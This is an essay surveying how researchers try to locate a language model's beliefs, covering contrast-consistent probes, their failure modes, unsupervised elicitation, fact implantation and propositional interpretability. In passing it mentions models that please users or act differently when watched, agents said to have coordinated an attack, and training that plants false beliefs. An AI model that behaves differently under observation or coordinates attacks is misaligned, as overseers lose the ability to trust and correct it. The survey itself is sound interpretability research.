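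DeVita proposes to replace talk of beliefs with talk of "cognitive graphs". In the graph that corresponds to belief, a question selects some of the information available to a system, and the system produces an answer with a degree of certainty between 0 and 1. For example, it might answer that the sky is blue with a certainty of 0.9. DeVita calls this a B-state. The description is neutral about psychology, but it treats each answer separately, so a system that was 90 per cent certain that the sky is blue and also 90 per cent certain that it is not would be in two valid B-states. To exclude that, DeVita would have to add a rule about how a system's states fit together and then decide how often a system could break it.

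## Can consistency alone locate a model's beliefs?

A language model's answers are weak evidence of its beliefs if it adjusts them to please the user or suit a role. Researchers can also examine the model's activations, the long lists of numbers its layers produce as it reads a text. These may encode whether the text is true even when the model's reply does not reflect it. A probe is a small classifier that reads information from activations.

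The simplest way to train a probe is to give it the activations for many sentences, each labelled true or false. But people can't supply labels for questions they can't answer, and the probe may learn to detect something that correlates with truth in the training sentences rather than truth itself. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe a probe that judged common facts with over 80 per cent accuracy. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent.

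Consistency seems to offer a way to find a model's beliefs without labeling statements as true or false. For example, anyone who is sure that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even should also be sure that it is not odd, even though nobody knows which it is. If little in a model besides its beliefs is consistent in this way, one could find the beliefs by searching for this consistency.

### Searching for something that behaves like truth

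*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method of this kind, called contrast-consistent search. The researchers answer each yes-or-no question both ways to make a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (*x*⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (*x*⁻). They then record the model's activations as it reads each text.

The two texts differ in their final word, "Yes" or "No", and in whether they are true. To stop the probe from learning to spot the word "Yes", the method normalises the activations by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". Suppose that each activation were a single number, 12 for a true "Yes" and 8 for a false one, but 5 for a true "No" and 1 for a false one. If true and false answers are equally common, the averages are 10 and 3. After subtraction,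 every true answer has the value 2 and every false answer −2, so the values differ only by truth.

The probe then turns each set of normalised activations into a number *p* between 0 and 1, which is meant to be the probability that the text is true. It does this by multiplying each activation by a weight, adding up the results and squeezing the total into that range. Training adjusts the weights to make the sum of two penalties, or losses, as small as possible:

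consistency loss = [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

The first is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is zero when at least one of them is zero. A few cases show why the method needs both:

| *p*(*x*⁺) | *p*(*x*⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
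| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe could score perfectly by answering 0.5 to everything if there were no confidence loss, or by calling everything false if there were no consistency loss. To answer a question, the researchers average *p*(*x*⁺) and 1 − *p*(*x*⁻), which gives 0.85 for the first row.

Burns and colleagues tried this on six models and ten sets of questions. They left one model out of the averages because its training had included nine of the ten sets. For the other five, the probe was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers, corrected for any bias towards one answer, and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained on correct labels. In another test, they put absurd statements before each question, such as a claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. One model's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the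 probe's rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent.

These results were encouraging for models that are now very old, but consistency may have contributed little to them. A simpler method, which ignores both losses and just finds the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most, scored 70.1 per cent. Most of the accuracy seems to have come from comparing the two members of each pair.

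### Any yes-or-no feature will do

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the two losses do not favour truth over other ways of assigning answers to questions. Its first theorem is that, for any rule *h* that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, some probe has the lowest possible loss and answers every question *q* with *h*(*q*). For example, *h* might assign 1 to questions that mention an animal and 0 to the rest.

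The proof is short. Let the probe give *p*(*x*⁺) = *h*(*q*) and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*(*q*). Then

consistency loss = [*h*(*q*) − (1 − (1 − *h*(*q*)))]² = [*h*(*q*) − *h*(*q*)]² = 0

confidence loss = min{*h*(*q*), 1 − *h*(*q*)}² = 0

The second line holds because *h*(*q*) is either 0 or 1, so one of the two numbers in the brackets is 0. Both losses are squares, which cannot be negative, so no probe can achieve a lower loss. The average of *p*(*x*⁺) and 1 − *p*(*x*⁻) is *h*(*q*), as the theorem requires.

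For ten questions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such rules. All of them have zero loss, but only one gets every answer right.

A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 and 0.2 to the two members of a pair, and we replace each number by one minus itself. The probe now gives 0.1 and 0.8, which is the opposite answer, but the sum still misses one by 0.1. We can make the probe give any answers we like by doing this for some questions and not others. The confidence loss changes slightly, because the original formula rewards numbers near 0 but not numbers near 1. Farquhar and colleagues correct this asymmetry, and with their formula the total loss stays the same.

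The theorems show that such probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that training will find them. A real probe can use only the information in a model's activations, which may not track whether a question mentions an animal. Burns and colleagues could therefore still be right that few features in an actual language model are as consistent as truth, but experiments would have to test this.

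### Bananas, sheds and Alice

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave the model Chinchilla film reviews to classify as positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the others. They trained 50 probes that differed only in their random starting weights. With these words added, the probes classified the reviews no better than chance, and a substantial number of them had learned to distinguish "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts perfectly.

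*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) suggests how a word that appears in both members of a pair could mislead a probe that looks for differences between them. A model might have a feature that is on for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and off for the other two combinations. In every pair, this feature is on for one member and off for the other, just as one member is true and the other false. Normalisation doesn't remove the feature, because it is on for half of the "positive" texts and half of the "negative" ones.

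Their remedy is to sort the pairs into clusters with similar activations and normalise each cluster separately. In a cluster of only banana pairs, the misleading feature is always on for "positive", so subtracting the average removes it. With a different model, Mistral-7B, this raised the probes' average accuracy on the reviews from 53 to 77 per cent.

A second experiment by Farquhar and colleagues used an opinion as the distraction. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everybody copies, then said that she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The probes mostly learned to track Alice's opinion instead of the review. They may have found a character's beliefs rather than the model's, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that they may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the text, which would not require any understanding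 of what Alice thinks.

They avoided this problem in a third experiment, where Alice never gave her opinion on the text in question. The examples in the prompt showed her misclassifying texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes then gave the wrong answers that Alice would give about companies, while doing well on other topics. This is better evidence of a simulated opinion, but Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the result with three other models. They also found that Alice's stated opinions had a weaker effect than Farquhar and colleagues had reported.

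Researchers can therefore deal with some distractions, and the experiments with Alice are less conclusive than those with bananas. But the worry about characters remains. When Laurito and colleagues told Mistral-7B that a careful Professor Smith was answering, the probes' accuracy on a set of tricky claims rose from 66 to 76 per cent, and normalising by cluster made no difference. A probe that detected the model's own beliefs should not depend on which character the prompt mentions.

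### Would more logic help?

A method that used more of logic than negation might have fewer false solutions. Burns and colleagues suggest using "and" to work out which of a probe's two answers means "true". Their losses don't determine this, because a probe that labels every truth false and every falsehood true is just as consistent as one that labels them correctly. But if two statements get different answers, exactly one is true, so joining them with "and" must produce a falsehood. The probe's answer to the joint statement must therefore mean "false".

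Let P be "the cup is red" and Q be "the cup is cracked". Negation consistency requires only that each statement and its denial get opposite values. For P, Q and "P and Q", this allows 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 assignments:

| P | Q | P and Q | Does it obey the rule for "and"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | Yes |
| true | true | false | No |
| true | false | true | No |
| true | false | false | Yes |
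| false | true | true | No |
| false | true | false | Yes |
| false | false | true | No |
| false | false | false | Yes |

The rule for "and" allows four of the eight ways to label two statements and their conjunction as true or false. It would rule out a probe that found a banana feature by accident, unless that feature's labels happened to follow the rule. It also rules out some probes that swap true and false, since reversing "true, false, false" gives "false, true, true", which breaks the rule.

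But suppose the model believes the cup is red and not cracked, and is playing a character who believes it is cracked and not red. The model's beliefs are in the fourth row and the character's are in the sixth, and both obey the rule. Adding statements with "or" or "if" would not help us tell them apart, because the values of those statements also follow from those of P and Q. With ten independent claims, 1,024 sets of opinions are consistent, however many compound statements we test. Probabilities allow even more, since any weighted mixture of the consistent rows is also consistent.

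Connections between concepts would rule out some combinations of beliefs. If everything cracked leaks, nobody can consistently believe that the cup is cracked and does not leak. But a character can accept that connection as easily as the model can. A purely formal test requires only consistency, so it cannot exclude a fully consistent character.

Simulated characters may not be fully consistent. A model that plays a flat-earther may work out only as many of the character's opinions as the conversation needs, and a long enough test might expose the gaps. Such a test seems promising for crude or eccentric roles, but much less so for a careful professor or for what most educated people think, because a model is likely to represent these opinions in detail.

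Burns has also argued that a model probably has only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the one that represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt the list would be short, because representing the opinions of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text on the internet. Even with a short list, researchers would need something other than consistency to choose from it. Interpreters of behaviour face much the same problem when several sets of goals fit everything an agent does.

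### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for counting something inside a model as a representation of its beliefs. All four come in degrees:

| Criterion | What it requires | Formal or substantive? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right where we would expect the model to know the answer | Substantive |
| Coherence | It obeys logic and probability, and gives the same result when we reword a sentence | Mostly formal |
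| Uniformity | It works in the same way for different subjects | Formal, but about how the model stores beliefs |
| Use | The model uses it as a belief when it works out what to say | Formal, though tests of it need assumptions about the model's aims |

We have to know what sentences mean to see that one rewords another, so coherence isn't purely formal. For example, "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same result as "the dog is to the left of the cup", though no rule about "and" or "not" connects them.

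The accuracy condition is a version of Davidson's principle that an interpreter should find an agent largely right. It excludes the flat-earther, whose opinions about geography are mostly wrong. But researchers can test accuracy only on questions with settled answers. On those questions, many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. A well-informed professor would agree with the model on nearly all the settled questions but might disagree on the open questions we most want to ask about.

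Uniformity would let researchers train a probe on statements about cities and use it on statements about medicine. The evidence for uniformity is mixed. Herrmann and Levinstein cite Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found that different directions separated true from false for positive and negative statements about cities. Lennart Bürger and others later found two directions, one general and one that depends on whether a statement contains a negation. I doubt that a lack of uniformity would show that a model had no beliefs, because an agent could store different kinds of beliefs in different ways. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that they require uniformity mainly because it makes beliefs easier to find.

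Use is the best hope of telling a model's beliefs apart from those of its characters. Researchers can test it by changing the model's activations and watching what the model does. In a hypothetical example from Herrmann and Levinstein, a user who is going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then shift its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it had been using the belief about umbrellas. The prediction assumes the model is trying to keep the user dry, since a model that wanted the user to get wet would respond in the opposite way.

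They argued for looking inside models partly because models did very little. In 2024 they wrote that language models do not plan for the long term and only produce text. This is out of date. OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack over many steps in July 2026, and agents now routinely use tools, notice failures and try something else. Researchers now have far more behaviour to interpret, but they still have good reason to look inside a model that might behave differently when it knows it is being watched.

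### Letting the model label its own examples

Later work combined consistency with a second requirement. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do not train a probe on activations. They give a model many unlabelled claims and search for the set of labels that makes the best sense to the model as a whole. Their score for a set of labels is

score = α × mutual predictability − number of inconsistencies

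where α sets the balance between the two parts. To measure mutual predictability, they hide each label in turn, ask how probable the model finds it given all the others, and add up the logarithms of these probabilities.

Their example has four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. There are 16 ways to label these true or false. Requiring exactly one claim in each opposing pair to be true leaves four. Of those, the labels that rate both honesty and correct code as more harmless score highest on mutual predictability, because a model that has learned something about harmlessness predicts that these two judgments go together.

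The search starts with a handful of random labels, typically eight. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the label the model finds most probable, repairs any inconsistency and usually keeps the change only if the score improves. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels. This table gives the percentage of correct answers for three tasks, using Llama 3 models:

| Task | Contrast-consistent probe | Model's own labels | Labels from people or answer keys |
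|---|---|---|---|
| Is this answer to a tricky question true? | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Which of two replies is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The method clearly outperforms contrast-consistent search, and Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability contributes more to this than consistency does. When they removed the consistency requirement, results on the first task became only moderately worse. On the third task, the search then nearly always gave every claim the same label, so the requirement was essential there.

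Mutual predictability depends on the content of claims, because it reflects which claims the model has learned to associate. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) makes this explicit in a theory of several such methods, where a set of answers is coherent to the extent that the whole set is likely under the pre-trained model. The search uses no labels, but the full process is partly supervised under this theory, since the model has already learned from a huge amount of human text.

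The method also finds only concepts that are prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues invented a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way to know this, and the method did no better than guessing. I suspect it would have a related problem when prompts ask the model to play a character. A flat-earther's opinions are easy to predict from one another, so if the prompts made that role prominent enough, the search might settle on the flat-earther's labels. High accuracy on ordinary questions does not rule this out, because the most prominent opinions on those questions are usually correct.

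### Implanting a fact

Researchers rarely know what a model believes before they test a method for finding out. One way around this is to give the model a belief. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) discusses an experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues altered a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, so the change affected more than one sentence. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The new fact lacked some of the connections that a person's belief about the tower would have.

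*Believe It or Not* (Slocum et al., 2025) tested how deeply such facts can be implanted in a model. The tests checked whether the model applied an implanted fact to distantly related questions, whether it held on to the fact when challenged, and whether probes could distinguish the fact from things the model had learned in the ordinary way. Direct editing and simple prompting did not implant facts deeply. Training on many invented documents that took the fact for granted often did, but facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained fragile, and their internal representations looked different from those of ordinarily learned facts.

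This is to be expected if a belief depends on its connections to other beliefs, since a false claim about gravity conflicts with far more established beliefs than a false claim about an obscure treaty does. The tests apply a stricter standard of consistency than contrast-consistent search does, because they check whether a fact fits with everything else the model relies on. But the experimenters choose the fact in advance, so a method that detects a belief they implanted may still miss one they never thought to look for.

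### Keeping a log of a system's thoughts

Chalmers's more ambitious aim, which he calls propositional interpretability, is to work out a system's propositional attitudes from its internal mechanisms and behaviour. His central challenge is to build a "thought logger" that would list a system's most important attitudes as they change. During a chess game, it might record that the system has the goal of winning, is 80 per cent confident that a certain queen move will win, and therefore adopts the goal of making that move.

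A list of active concepts would not be enough, because the concepts of killing and of humans could be active whether the system is representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. A list of contents would not be enough either, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that wants a war to start.

Chalmers places this project in the tradition of radical interpretation. Davidson's interpreter works from behaviour and Lewis's from all the physical facts, while an interpreter of an AI system can work from its program, weights and activations. He thinks the interpreter will need two principles to get from these to attitudes. According to the information principle, what a state represents depends on what it correlates with. For example, a unit might be active mainly when the model sees cats. According to the use principle, it depends on the state's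 effects, such as making the model talk about cats. Ordinary probes rely mostly on information, but researchers can add evidence of use by intervening on the activations. In one study of the board game Othello, researchers changed the activations for a black piece to those for a white one, and the model chose moves that suited the white piece better.

Some probes can detect a form of predication. Chalmers describes work by Jiahai Feng and colleagues in which one probe finds names in the model's activations, a second finds countries, and a third finds which name the model has bound to which country. Together they can recover the content that Greg lives in Italy. This would distinguish a model that represents Greg as living in Italy and Maria in France from one that has only registered two names and two countries. The probes still fall well short of a thought logger, because the researchers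 must decide in advance which kinds of thing to look for. They also don't show whether the model believes that Greg lives in Italy or is only keeping track of a story.

Other methods have different gaps, and The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers* summarises his assessment of two. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, have found millions of features in a single model, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, but these are mostly concepts and seldom complete attitudes. A model's written reasoning contains complete thoughts but is often an unreliable account of how the model reached its answer. Chalmers expects the project to take decades.

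### Believing something or only accepting it

Friedman and Duede (2026) object to this approach in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, arguing that probes can't tell belief from acceptance. To accept something, in a sense they take from Michael Bratman, is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A traveller with a flight to catch may plan as if her train will be late, but she might not if she were only meeting a friend for coffee. Her evidence about the train is the same in both cases, so her belief should be too. Her plans differ because a delay would have worse consequences when she has a flight to catch.

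A claim that an agent accepts without believing can still meet all four criteria that Herrmann and Levinstein propose. It may well be true, it has to fit with the other things the agent takes for granted, it can concern any subject, and it guides action. Friedman and Duede say that to find out whether an agent believes a claim or only accepts it, we have to vary the evidence and the stakes separately and see which makes a difference. They therefore want interpreters to begin with behaviour in many different settings. For a language model, that means changing its instructions, the user's requests, the tools it can use and how much of the conversation it can look back on.

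Friedman and Duede give the example of an experiment by Jiayi Geng and colleagues. Models said, for instance, whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and then chose between disposable and reusable cutlery. After the models debated the issue or read about it, many of their stated opinions changed, and their choices shifted too. Friedman and Duede consider this finding useful whether or not the models had beliefs, because users can be warned that a model may act differently after a long conversation.

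Friedman and Duede are right that no probe trained on a single list of true and false sentences could separate belief from acceptance. But this is more a problem with relying on a single list than with examining a model's internals. Researchers could run the same probe while raising the stakes, then while changing the evidence, and compare the results. Friedman and Duede partly allow for this, since they object to relying on internal evidence alone and grant that such evidence may produce important results. Behavioural evidence is also limited, because many combinations of beliefs and goals can explain the same actions, and a model may act differently in tests.

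Combining the two kinds of evidence could also help with Professor Smith. Suppose a probe finds a feature that matches the professor's opinions on a disputed medical question. The researchers could end the role-play, give the model a practical task whose success depends on the answer, and check whether the feature keeps its value and still affects what the model does. If the feature changes or stops affecting what the model does once the role-play ends, it probably represented only the professor's view. The case for calling it the model's own belief is much stronger if it keeps affecting the model's behavior across several roles and tasks, and changes when the model reads a good new study.
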